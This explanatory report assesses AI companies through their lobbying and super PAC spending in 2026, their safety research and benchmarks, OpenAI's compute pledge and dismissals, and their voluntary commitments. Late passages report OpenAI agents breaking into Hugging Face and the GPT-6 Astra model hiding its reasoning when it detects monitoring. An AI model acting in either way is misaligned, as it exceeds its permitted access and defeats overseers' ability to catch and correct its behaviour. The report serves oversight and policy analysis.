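OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, up 23% from the previous quarter and 61% from a year earlier. These figures come from *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a Washington watchdog.

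A 23% increase implies about $6.1 million in the second quarter, which is hard to reconcile with press reports of that quarter's filings. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic spent $3.17 million combined and that Anthropic alone outspent Nvidia. Axios reported $1.2 million for OpenAI. That leaves roughly $1.97 million for Anthropic and less than that for Nvidia, so the three companies together would have spent at most about $5.1 million.

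Double counting may explain the missing million. Outside lobbying firms file their own reports on each client, and companies normally include those firms' fees in their own totals, so adding the two sets of reports counts some money twice. Amended filings are another possible explanation, but neither is established. The increase is probably real if POGO counted both quarters in the same way, but the $7.5 million needs checking against each company's own report before anyone relies on it.

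The table shows the figures by company, in millions of dollars. The 2025 totals come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, citing Bloomberg, and the half-year totals come from PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC*, citing the Financial Times. Meta's third-quarter figure comes from Gold (2026), *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. A blank cell means the figure is missing, not zero.

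| Company | 2025 | First half of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.29 | | 5.99 | 5.9 |
| Google (Alphabet) | 13.10 | | 3.57 | |
| Microsoft | 9.36 | | 2.69 | |
| Anthropic | | 3.53 | about 1.97 | |
| OpenAI | | 2.22 | 1.2 | |
| Nvidia | 4.9 | | below Anthropic | |

These sums measure how much companies spent on lobbying, but not which policies they lobbied for. Anthropic spent more than OpenAI and has asked for binding federal rules, and POGO noted that some companies favour more oversight. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, therefore can't be right in telling POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute made a more careful claim, telling the Financial Times that the lobbying was as much about deterring regulation as about winning government support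 for the industry. That may well be true of the industry as a whole, but the filings can't establish it for any one company.

### Trade associations

A trade association signs its letters in its own name, usually without listing which members agreed. Four have been active on AI safety bills: CCIA (the Computer & Communications Industry Association), TechNet, the New York group Tech:NYC, and the AI Alliance, which Meta and IBM founded in 2023. They opposed or sought to change bills on which some of their members had said little or taken a milder position.

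The Future of Life Institute listed TechNet's opposition to SB 53 under Google. TechNet's submission shows that it opposed the bill, and the membership list shows that Google was a member. Neither document shows that Google asked for this position, voted for it or agreed with it. To attribute the opposition to Google, an assessor would need further evidence, such as minutes showing that Google's representative approved the submission, or a record of a Google lobbyist making the same request to legislators. A public statement from Google disagreeing with TechNet would be evidence against the attribution. Without evidence either way, Google's entry should read "no stated position; member of an association that opposed the bill".

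The link to Meta is somewhat stronger on New York's RAISE Act. Three groups affiliated with Meta opposed the bill, so Meta had three chances to object to that position. A founder also usually has more influence than a member that only pays dues. But the groups share other members too, so it is still an inference that Meta opposed the act through them.

Money is even harder to trace through an association. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted a combined $20 million of lobbying by 11 technology companies and their trade associations in the first quarter of 2026. Nobody can divide an association's part of that total among its members. Associations also don't have to name who paid for a particular campaign. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* (2026) gives the example of the US Chamber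 of Commerce, whose members include Meta, Microsoft and IBM.

A company does not control a trade association with many members, but it can dissent publicly or leave. If it does neither while the association opposes a bill the company claims to support, an assessor should record the company's stated support alongside the association's opposition and ask the company to explain.

### The money in the 2026 midterms

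Super PACs report their donors and their spending on each federal race to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Two super PAC networks did most of the AI-related spending in the 2026 midterms.

Leading the Future, a political spending network that began in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. It works through Think Big, which spends on Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans. Molly White's publication Citation Needed, which tracks these networks, lists Leading the Future's main backers as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife Anna. Public First began a few months later to oppose Leading the Future and asks for stronger safeguards. It also has a committee for each party, and its nonprofit parent, Public First Action, has received money from Anthropic. *Anthropic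 CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported in July that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the Public First network.

Their largest fight was a June primary in New York's 12th District, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, sought the Democratic nomination. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) used FEC records to put the two networks' combined spending for and against Bores at $21.3 million. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported over $8.1 million against him and about $15 million for him, or about $23 million in total. The lower total looks more likely, because Citation Needed had counted $15.6 million of Public First spending in support of all Democrats by July, and $15 million for Bores would have left almost nothing for the others.

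Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Lasher later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). So Leading the Future helped defeat Bores but didn't get a representative who shared its aims.

Afterwards the network turned to safer seats. Stan reports that it spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on candidates who were already likely to win. The competitive race it spent the most on was for the South Carolina Senate seat, where it backed the Republican Darline Graham, who lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. Stan put that spending at $4.8 million, while White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, put it at nearly $4.1 million. White published on the morning after the vote and Stan a day later, so late filings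 may explain some of the difference. More of it may come from which committees each of them counted, since a newer affiliate, Building the Future, had also spent about $400,000 on Graham.

Public First had mixed results. Manny Rutinel won a Colorado House seat after the network spent $600,000 against the incumbent, but Rhett Marques lost in November after it spent $960,000 supporting him in an Alabama primary. White found that the side backed by crypto and AI money lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. This count combines two industries and both AI camps, so it can't show that voters rejected either camp's policy. Democrats also won control of Congress that night (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), and many of the Republicans might have lost regardless of who funded them.

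The advertisements are a poor guide to what donors want. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one that praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future even spent $200,000 on a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, according to Hashim and Irwin. A network's stated policy aims are better evidence of what its donors want than the candidates it supports.

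Meta put most of its political money into state politics, which FEC records don't cover. Public Citizen reports that Meta gave $65 million to state-level super PACs to oppose lawmakers who support AI regulation. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an anonymous tracker and so a weaker source, lists $45 million for the committee American Tech Excellence and $20 million for META California, which also total $65 million. It described both as dormant in June. Two other committees, for Texas and Illinois, were active. Meta's committees had spent only $1.9 million in all, so most of the $65 million had not yet paid for any campaigning.

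### Why the totals disagree

Newspapers and campaign groups published totals for AI election money ranging from $43 million to $250 million. Most of these totals are compatible because they cover different things at different dates.

Election spending is the easiest to compare. In June, Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) put spending on congressional races at $43.3 million, citing OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks campaign money. Jenkins (2026), in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, reported $55.5 million by August, and after the election Stan reported $79 million across 68 seats. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, reported $250 million, but about $170 million of that came from crypto, which leaves about $80 million for AI. The Jenkins, Stan and White figures all come from White's tracker, so their agreement isn't independent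 confirmation.

Donation totals are larger than spending totals because donors give money before committees spend it, and some of it goes to nonprofits. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) put gifts from AI companies and prominent individuals to super PACs and nonprofits at over $180 million. It described them as an open effort to elect candidates with the right policies. That description doesn't fit Anthropic's share, which the company barred from use in elections. Public Citizen's $60 million total covers only corporate contributions in FEC records through March 2026.

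Leading the Future has announced far more money than its filings show. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) noted that it filed $50.1 million for 2025 but announced more than $125 million. In April it announced over $140 million for itself and its affiliates. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that the main committee received $25 million in new donations that quarter, which brings the filed total to about $75 million. The other $65 million might be pledges, or money for its nonprofit, Build American AI, which does not disclose its donors. Pledges can also be withdrawn. In September 2026 it emerged that Brockman had pulled a $25 million gift after OpenAI staff objected.

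The network reported no new donations in the third quarter, had spent $28.4 million by mid-October and held just over $20 million. So over $25 million of the money in its filings went to something other than the reported campaign spending, perhaps overheads or affiliated groups. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) describes Leading the Future transferring $20 million to its two party committees, so adding up what each committee received would count that money twice.

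In July, Citation Needed listed Public First's three super PACs as having raised $9.2 million and spent $20.8 million. Spending can exceed reported income because committees have to report large campaign expenditures within a day or two but disclose most donations later. The parent nonprofit claimed to have raised over $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), and only $20 million of that came from Anthropic. Citation Needed's description of the network as "funded chiefly" by Anthropic was therefore doubtful.

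Filings also may not show where the money went. Birnbaum (2026) reported for Bloomberg that the Campaign Legal Center had complained to the FEC that Think Big and American Mission routed over 90% of their spending through newly formed Delaware companies with no public presence. If the complaint is right, an outsider can see how much the committees spent on each race but not who did the work.

### When does money count as the company's position?

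Reporters often write "OpenAI's super PAC" or "Anthropic's super PAC". Whether these phrases are fair depends on who gave the money and in what capacity. The following rule treats all the companies alike:

- **Company funds** count as the company's position, within any limits the company put on their use.
- **An officer acting in role** also counts. Signs of this are a job that covers political work, or the use of company staff, time or authority.
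- **An officer acting privately** does not count, even if the officer is the chief executive. The gift goes under the person's name, as evidence of what someone with power in the company wants.
- **An investor's money** does not count unless the company asked for it or directed its use. Investors hold shares in many companies and have aims of their own.

Meta is the clearest case because it funded its state committees itself. Those committees were set up to oppose lawmakers who favour AI regulation, so that opposition belongs in Meta's record, though only as a general position.

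OpenAI has tried to distance itself from its executives' political activities, and the Brockmans' $25 million to Leading the Future was private money. The $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz is an investor's money, not OpenAI's. Public Citizen attributes that sum to the firm, while Stan, relying on Fortune, attributes $25 million each to its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. These are probably two descriptions of the same money.

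Hashim and Irwin report that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, helped to found Leading the Future along with Brockman. Lehane's role is harder to treat as a private interest because influencing AI policy is his job, but no public document shows that OpenAI authorised it. The fair entry is "probable involvement in founding the network; no company funding shown". His involvement matters because OpenAI endorsed an audit law in Illinois in May 2026, while the network he had helped to create wanted Congress to override state laws. In October Sam Altman told an interviewer that AI money in politics was clearly not working, but he was judging its results and did not disown the network's aims.

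Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action are company funds. Anthropic (2026) reported two equal donations, $40 million in total, and stated that neither could be used to influence any federal, state or local election. They count as support for the safeguards Anthropic has proposed, but not as election spending. Amodei's $1 million counts as a private gift under the same rule as Brockman's. Someone could reasonably object that a chief executive never acts privately on the central political question facing the company, but they should then also attribute Brockman's gift, which was 25 times larger, to OpenAI.

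*Transformer*'s "Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections" reported that Anthropic disclosed the restriction only when a journalist asked whether the first gift complied with a ban on political contributions by government contractors. Until then, major newspapers had assumed that the money would pay for campaign advertising, and neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had corrected them. *Transformer* argued that the misunderstanding made Public First look like a more credible opponent to Leading the Future than it was.

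The restriction is also weaker than it sounds. Public First Action's tax status lets it work on elections only if that is not its primary activity, which usually means spending less than half its money on them. Anthropic's $40 million pays for other work, so it increases the amount of other donors' money that the group can lawfully spend on elections. Some advertising also falls between election work and education. Public First Action ran an advertisement stating that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and urging people to call him about AI safeguards. The advertisement may count as education because it did not tell anyone how to vote.

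Money spent in favour of regulation can serve a company's interests as much as money spent against it. Citation Needed notes that critics have accused Anthropic of seeking policies that would benefit its business. Anthropic's July statement gives them some basis for this. In it, the company asks for testing requirements, but also for tighter export controls on chips and action against distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. The last two measures would hold back Chinese competitors, whereas Anthropic would have to meet the testing requirements too. An assessor can distinguish between such policies by recording, for each one a company pays to promote, what burden it would place on that company and which competitors it would hurt.

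## Judging a company's safety research

A company criticised for its lobbying can answer that it also pays for a great deal of safety research. How much that answer is worth depends on the research, and six questions cover most of what an assessor needs to know about it:

1. How much research does the company do, in staff, computing power and papers?
2. Which risks does it study?
3. Does the work reduce those risks or mainly improve the product?
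4. Can outsiders check the results and use them?
5. Do the results change the company's decisions?
6. Would the company have done the work anyway, for commercial reasons?

The questions get harder towards the end of the list. Counting papers only takes patience, but answering the last question means estimating what a company would have done in circumstances that never arose. An overall grade, such as those in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, has to combine answers to the easy questions with judgements about the hard ones.

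### How much research, and on which risks

Counts of safety staff depend on what a company calls a safety team. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported the end of a seven-person group that OpenAI had created to promote its mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone. OpenAI moved all seven to other teams. The closure doesn't show how many people at OpenAI worked on technical safety before or afterwards.

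Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, counted papers instead. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They classed 1,178 of these as safety and reliability research. An OpenAI model helped to sort them into eight categories, such as model alignment (making a model behave as its developer intends), testing and evaluation, and ethics and bias. For most comparisons, they divided the credit for each paper among its authors' employers, so a paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

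By this count, 16% of the companies' papers were about safety and reliability, compared with 12% of the universities'. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for such work than any of the universities. The companies concentrated on alignment and testing models before release, and left most of the research on ethics and bias to academics.

Strauss and colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for words linked to risks that appear once people use a model. These results are the study's most useful part for judging priorities.

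| Topic | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Accuracy, including hallucinations and coding errors | 28 | 24 |
| Behaviour, including persuasion and flattery | 16 | 6 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |

The universities published more than twice as many papers overall, but the companies published nearly as many on accuracy, the topic on this list that paying customers are most likely to notice. None of the papers on behaviour dealt with addiction or people forming relationships with chatbots, although families had already sued the company Character.ai over harm to teenagers.

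The study's headline figure is that only 4% of all the companies' generative AI papers dealt with these high-risk areas. Reading this as 4% of their safety papers would make their safety research seem narrower than it was. The universities' figure was also low, at 6%.

Paper counts also leave a lot out. Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards, the documents in which companies report a new model's risks and test results, so their data omits much of the testing that laws such as SB 53 address. They did not collect papers from Meta's website. They also noticed that their data lacked the citations for an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions. That paper had about 13,000 citations, compared with a total of 17,709 for all the OpenAI papers they counted.

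Unpublished work is missing too. Google DeepMind's output of public papers fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. The company may have been keeping results from competitors, or its researchers may have moved to work on the Gemini models. Either could be true whether or not the company was doing less safety research.

Whether the companies chose the wrong topics depends partly on which risks a reader fears most. Strauss and colleagues blame the choice on commercial incentives and what they call "x-risk" ideology, a preoccupation with AI that might threaten human survival. Someone who shares that preoccupation would conclude from the same numbers that the companies were studying the right things. The state laws on frontier models deal mainly with catastrophic harm, so research on testing before release fits them fairly well. But it helps little in judging whether a company takes seriously the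 risks that a bill on children's chatbots would address.

### Does a better safety score mean a safer model?

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to tell whether a higher score on a benchmark, a standard test for models, reflects progress on safety or general improvement in the model. If scores on a safety benchmark rise whenever models become more capable, a company can raise its score by training a larger model, without doing any safety work. Presenting the higher score as progress on safety would then be safetywashing.

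The researchers first collected many models' scores on 12 ordinary benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. They then combined these into one capability score per model using principal component analysis, which weights the tests so that the combined scores differ as much as possible between models. For the 26 chat models in the main analysis, this score accounted for about 71% of the variation in results. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by their score on a safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

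In an invented example of the calculation, five models take a quiz about common misconceptions and a test of how often they resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its rules.

| Model | Capability score | Misconceptions quiz | Jailbreaks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3.0 | 31% | 62% |
| B | −1.2 | 38% | 80% |
| C | 0.1 | 55% | 41% |
| D | 1.5 | 49% | 71% |
| E | 2.6 | 66% | 55% |

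Spearman's correlation measures the agreement between two rankings. It is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. It equals 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. On the quiz, only C and D are out of order, by one place each, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. On the jailbreak test, the ranks differ by 2, 3, 2, 0 and 3 places, so Σd² is 26 and the correlation is 1 − 156/120, or −0.3.

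If model E's maker advertised the model's 66% on the quiz as a safety achievement, a sceptic could reply that E scored well because it is the most capable of the five. That objection would not apply to model B's 80% on jailbreaks, because the more capable models did no better on that test.

The real results varied widely. Ren and colleagues called a correlation below 0.4 low. For comparison, ordinary capability benchmarks correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average.

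| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |
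| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

"Safetywashing" found that about half of the safety benchmarks it examined mostly tracked capability. It criticised Google DeepMind for presenting higher scores on one part of a bias benchmark as a safety result, even though that part had a correlation of 0.77 with capability and the benchmark's creators had included it only for comparison. The benchmarks on which more capable models scored worse may matter more for policy. These models were more sycophantic and knew more that could help someone build a weapon, so a company can't expect either problem to disappear as its models improve.

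One weakness of the test is that it compares different models, whereas a safety researcher usually wants to know what a technique does to one model. Suppose a company trains two versions of model D, and the version with a new safety method scores 70% on the misconceptions quiz. The 0.9 correlation is no objection to that result if the two versions are equally capable. Ren and colleagues accept that holding the model constant would solve the problem, but argue that researchers have often ignored such rules once a benchmark became popular.

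This is also the main dispute over scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Researchers in this field often use hard question sets such as GPQA, on which scores correlated with capability at 0.78. Defenders can answer that the raw score doesn't matter because the experiments measure how much a supervision method helps. Ren and colleagues reply that existing evaluations fail to separate the method's effect from the model's capability. Each side could be right about different papers, so an assessor has to check what each experiment held constant.

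A high correlation does not mean that the improvement is worthless, either. A model that makes fewer false claims about medicines because it is more capable is safer in that respect. But the correlation suggests that the improvement would have come anyway, so the company deserves little credit for it as safety work. A low correlation proves even less, since a benchmark that awarded random scores would have a correlation near zero. Ren and colleagues say that a low correlation does not establish a benchmark's quality.

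The correlations are also old. The sample's strongest models included Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, which are far less capable than today's models, and correlations can change as models do. Ren and colleagues suspect that some older robustness tests once measured something separate from general ability but no longer do. They recommended reporting the correlation with capability for every new safety benchmark, and readers could reasonably ask a company that quotes a safety score in 2026 for a current correlation. The method can't assess work that has no benchmark, such as an investigation of why a model misbehaved.

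### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute

Research on future systems is less likely to improve a current product, so a company's willingness to fund it is better evidence of its priorities. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a new team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised that 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" would go to this problem "over the next four years". Compute, the processing power needed to train and run models, is the scarcest resource in an AI company.

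The wording gave OpenAI a lot of leeway. "Secured to date" fixed the amount at the July 2023 level. If OpenAI had 100 units of compute then, its pledge was 20 units, which would be only 2% of its compute if the total later reached 1,000. "Over the next four years" set no schedule for providing the compute. OpenAI also expected many teams to contribute, so it could argue that not all of the compute had to go to the Superalignment team.

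OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later, in May 2024, after both leaders resigned, and reassigned the roughly 25 people who remained. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to six people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received anything close to the promised share. Managers had routinely turned down the team's requests for extra processors between quarterly budgets. One of the six said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth.

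Leike wrote publicly that the team had been "struggling for compute". Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members tried and failed to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. Another said the shortage had existed from the start. The sources were anonymous, partly because former employees who criticised OpenAI then risked losing their equity under its exit agreements. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions.

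In July 2024, the Office of Senator Schatz published a letter asking OpenAI what steps it was taking to dedicate the promised 20% or, if it was not, what percentage it was dedicating. According to BNN Bloomberg (2024), the company replied that it would keep its promise over multiple years. Altman then wrote in a post quoted by NDTV that the commitment was to "safety efforts across the entire company".

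This promise is much easier to keep. The 2023 announcement described the new team's work as an addition to OpenAI's existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. If "safety efforts across the entire company" includes that existing work, OpenAI could reach 20% partly by counting work it was already doing.

In April 2026 Tech Brew, citing the New Yorker, reported that the team had received only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on its oldest hardware. This is consistent with what Kahn's sources said. It does not prove that OpenAI broke the promise as written, because the four years run until July 2027 and other teams' work may count. But the team no longer exists, so it can't use any compute in the fourth year, and people who joined it in 2023 could reasonably have expected more than 2%. The fairest entry is "the team did not receive the promised share; OpenAI later described the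 promise more broadly; compliance can't be verified without OpenAI's compute records".

The episode should count for less when comparing OpenAI with its rivals, because a rival that gave 1% of its compute to long-term safety research without announcing a target would have attracted no criticism. Asking every company for the same number, calculated in the same way, would be fairer than examining only the one that made a promise.

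### Control over researchers and their findings

A company can influence its researchers without falsifying anything, by refusing permission to publish, assigning people to other projects or dismissing them. Industry-funded research in medicine and tobacco raises similar worries. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on colleagues who wanted to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as people in every area. He also thought the communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish. Kokotajlo is a critic of OpenAI and named no suppressed paper, and the company did not respond to Fortune, so his account is worth investigating but not established.

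OpenAI's dismissal of three safety staff, which became public on 1 October 2026, raised the same issue more sharply. The three were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the independent nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident.

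OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired mishandled sensitive information. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company described a "breach of trust", said an investigation had found violations of clear policies, and maintained that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, adds that OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct but disclosed no specific reasons.

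The three responded on 8 October with a four-page letter and separate posts. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only orally, that it had fired him for how he had communicated with METR, and added that "talking to METR was my job". Wang said the company cited her access to an executive's email, but that it had given her the access for recruiting and she had asked for its removal when she no longer needed it. Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In the letter, the three denied leaking to a news site concerns about monitoring OpenAI's new Astra model, and said Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

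These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because an employee can break an information policy while doing legitimate safety work, and a company can enforce a policy strictly against people it already finds inconvenient. To decide between the accounts, an outsider would need the policies, the findings of OpenAI's investigation and some idea of how the company treated other employees who did similar things. Without that evidence, both "OpenAI fired three researchers for raising safety concerns" and "three researchers violated policy" are allegations.

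Whoever is right, many staff will say less if they can't tell which conversations with an outside auditor are safe. The three wrote that they feared OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending METR's work or narrowing its access. A company that wanted to reassure its staff could publish rules on what they may tell an auditor and let someone outside management review any dismissal connected with an audit.

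### Findings that count against the company

Despite these problems, some of the most valuable safety research could hardly be done outside these companies. A company's researchers can test a model months before release, while there is still time to change it. They also have records of how it behaves in use, which Strauss and colleagues found outsiders rarely get. When they publish a finding that makes their employer's product look worse, it deserves particular weight, because the company had a reason to withhold it.

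OpenAI did this when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, disclosing that the model was "less monitorable" than before and showed signs of hiding its reasoning when it detected that it was being watched. Developers often monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the text it produces while working through a problem, so hidden reasoning makes misbehaviour harder to catch. Like sycophancy in Ren and colleagues' sample, monitorability had become worse in a more capable model.

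In a letter to Altman published six days later, Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote that the disclosure showed the need for compulsory independent audits of the kind his Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026). His source for the disclosure was a post by Korbak, whom OpenAI dismissed within a month. The published accounts do not connect the dismissal to that post.

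The letter is a clear case of a legislator using a company's own finding to argue for regulating it, although the bill was already his and the disclosure only strengthened his argument. A group of House members did something similar with OpenAI's disclosures about Hugging Face. In a letter published by the Office of Representative Casar, they called for hearings and federal guardrails and complained that the company had not released the relevant logs.

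A company can limit even this kind of openness by controlling access. The Office of Senator Blumenthal, citing the New York Times, alleged that OpenAI had set the terms of the outside investigation and supplied data on only one week of the agents' activity. Other researchers later found nearly 20,000 posts that the agents had left on an abandoned German website. If the allegation is right, OpenAI's cooperation produced real information about the incident but did not show its full extent.

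Blumenthal also asked why OpenAI had released Astra when it knew the model was harder to monitor. The finding did not stop the release, though it may have led to safeguards he did not know about. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public, which is a clearer example of test results changing a decision. The two models posed different dangers, and one decision from each company is not enough to rank the companies. An assessor should look for more findings and the decisions that followed, with dates for both, including cases where a company found a problem and went ahead.

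### From research to conduct under a law

Good research is decent evidence that a company could comply with a safety law. A developer that already tests for dangerous capabilities has the staff and methods a testing requirement would call for, and it will struggle to argue that such testing is impossible. Its publications also make it harder to claim ignorance. After the Astra disclosure, for example, OpenAI can't credibly tell a regulator that it didn't know about the monitoring problem.

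A company's safety research is a separate matter from its willingness to accept regulation. While research is voluntary, management decides which projects get compute, what to publish and whether a worrying result delays a launch. A law would take some of those decisions away, and even a company that does excellent research may resist that, perhaps because it sincerely trusts its own experts more than a new agency. Fear of fines, meanwhile, may lead a company that does almost no safety research to comply fully.

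How a company treats research that has become inconvenient is a better guide than how much research it does. OpenAI's record on this is mixed. It invited METR in and published an unflattering finding about Astra, but by several accounts it gave its long-term safety team far too little compute, and it dismissed METR's main technical contact without publicly explaining why. That record would justify a legislator in requiring access for auditors by law instead of relying on invitations, though it would not justify predicting that OpenAI would defy such a law.

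A law would also change the incentives to publish. Today a company that admits a flaw risks bad press and a letter from a senator. If the admission could also be used against it in an enforcement case, its lawyers might advise researchers to write less down. Audits that check a company against its own framework, as in Illinois, give even a candid company a reason to promise less. Legislators can reduce these effects by requiring every developer to report certain results and by punishing concealment more heavily than disclosure.

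## Checking whether public commitments were kept

Managers can change a company's research plans without telling anyone, but outsiders can compare a published promise with what the company did. The comparison should start from the promise's original wording, because companies replace their policy pages and news reports often make a promise sound firmer than it was.

The next step is to separate promises that an outsider could test from those that nobody could. An outsider can check a promise to publish a report every six months by looking at the publication dates, but no evidence could show that a company had failed to "prioritise safety". Many promises also cover only some models, expire when a law comes in, or lapse if a rival behaves badly, and these conditions are often in footnotes and appendices. Once the conditions are clear, an assessor can look for evidence that the company did what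 it promised, then read later versions of the promise to see whether it changed.

A company has broken a promise if the promise was in force, its conditions were met and the company did not do what it promised. Rewriting the promise before those conditions were met is a lesser fault, but still a reason to trust the company's next promise less. Some promises are too vague to test. Even a fairly clear promise, such as OpenAI's pledge of computing power for safety, can be impossible to check if only the company has the evidence.

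### The White House commitments of 2023

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have people attack their models to find dangers, protect unreleased model weights from theft, reward outsiders who report flaws, and publish what their models can and cannot do.

The commitments that seven companies signed at the White House in July 2023 covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model then available. On a strict reading, a signatory that never surpassed GPT-4 had no commitments to keep. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own best. The companies also intended to follow the commitments only until regulations on the same issues came into force.

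Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. They used only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

OpenAI came top with 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%. The paper puts the average at 53%, although the company scores it lists average 52.5%. The worst results were for protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which can't be right. Only five companies scored above zero and none scored above 66.7%, so the average could not exceed 20.8%.)

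The 11 companies that scored zero may still have guarded their models, because a zero means that the search found no public document good enough to earn the point. Only the commitment on public reporting, one of eight, required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to describe its defences to potential thieves. Wang and colleagues accept this, but they reply that at least one company disclosed something on each of the three security indicators, so the others could probably say more without helping an attacker.

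High scores need the same caution. The average for watermarking was 92%, largely because companies that make no images or audio got the points automatically. All 16 companies got a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. The scoring also required a lot of judgement. Before discussing their differences, the two scorers agreed on 76% of the decisions, while random scoring would have produced agreement on about half.

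Public reporting is the exception, because a company that publishes nothing has failed to report. OpenAI missed two of the seven public reporting indicators because, by the paper's standard, it had not adequately reported its main model's limitations or the uses the model was suited to. These two misses are better evidence of an unkept promise than any company's zero for weight security, even though OpenAI had the highest overall score.

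### The Seoul commitments of 2024

One promise in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments is much easier to check. Each company that signed them was to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, counted 12 companies with such frameworks in early 2026. Even if all 12 were among the 20 companies that signed in Seoul, the other eight had published nothing comparable a year after the deadline.

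The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to early June, found no published framework at Mistral or at the Chinese developer Z.ai. Both companies had signed a commitment to publish one by a set date, Z.ai under its earlier name of Zhipu AI. Because the commitment was that specific, it is accurate to say that both companies broke it.

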